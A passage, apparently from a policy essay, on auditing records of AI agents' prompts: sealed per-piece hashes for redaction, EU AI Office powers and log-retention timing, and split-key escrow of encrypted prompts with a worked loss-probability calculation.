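Redaction works best when each piece of the input has its own sealed hash. A shop can then black out a customer's message but show an auditor the orchestrator's instruction, which the auditor can check against its hash without seeing the rest. The author, channel, time and length of each hidden piece should stay visible. Otherwise, whoever redacts the record could hide an important instruction, and the auditor would not know whether to ask for it. If the auditor is suspicious of a hidden piece, someone independent of the operator should read it and decide whether it can stay hidden.

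European law already provides for limited access of this kind. National authorities can ask the maker of a high-risk system for its logs, but must protect the trade secrets in them. The omnibus gives stronger powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the most capable models. The office handles most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms. It can order a company to explain one of these systems and to keep all the data needed to assess compliance, and it can appoint outside auditors. A company under investigation can see the office's file under negotiated terms that protect other parties' business secrets.

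An order to retain data cannot recover data that has already been deleted. Under the omnibus, the AI Office generally has five years from an infringement to impose a fine, whereas the minimum period for keeping logs is six months. The AI Office could therefore still have the power to fine a company more than four years after the company lawfully deleted the evidence. A company that learns of a complaint should stop routinely deleting data from the runs concerned, without waiting for an order.

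Escrow would protect against an operator that refuses to cooperate or goes out of business. The operator would encrypt its prompts and deposit them with an independent company, which would release them under agreed conditions, such as a court order or a serious incident. However, that company would hold the prompts of many operators, which would make it an attractive target.

Splitting the decryption key reduces that risk. Suppose the operator, an audit firm and the escrow company each hold a share, and any two shares open the archive. No single holder can read the prompts, and the operator cannot block access by withholding its share. If each holder has an independent 5% chance of losing its share, the chance of losing at least two is

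$$3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.7\%$$

compared with 5% for a key with a single holder. The arrangement would be excessive for a shop that refunds kettles, but it could suit an agent that screens thousands of job applicants or moves large sums.
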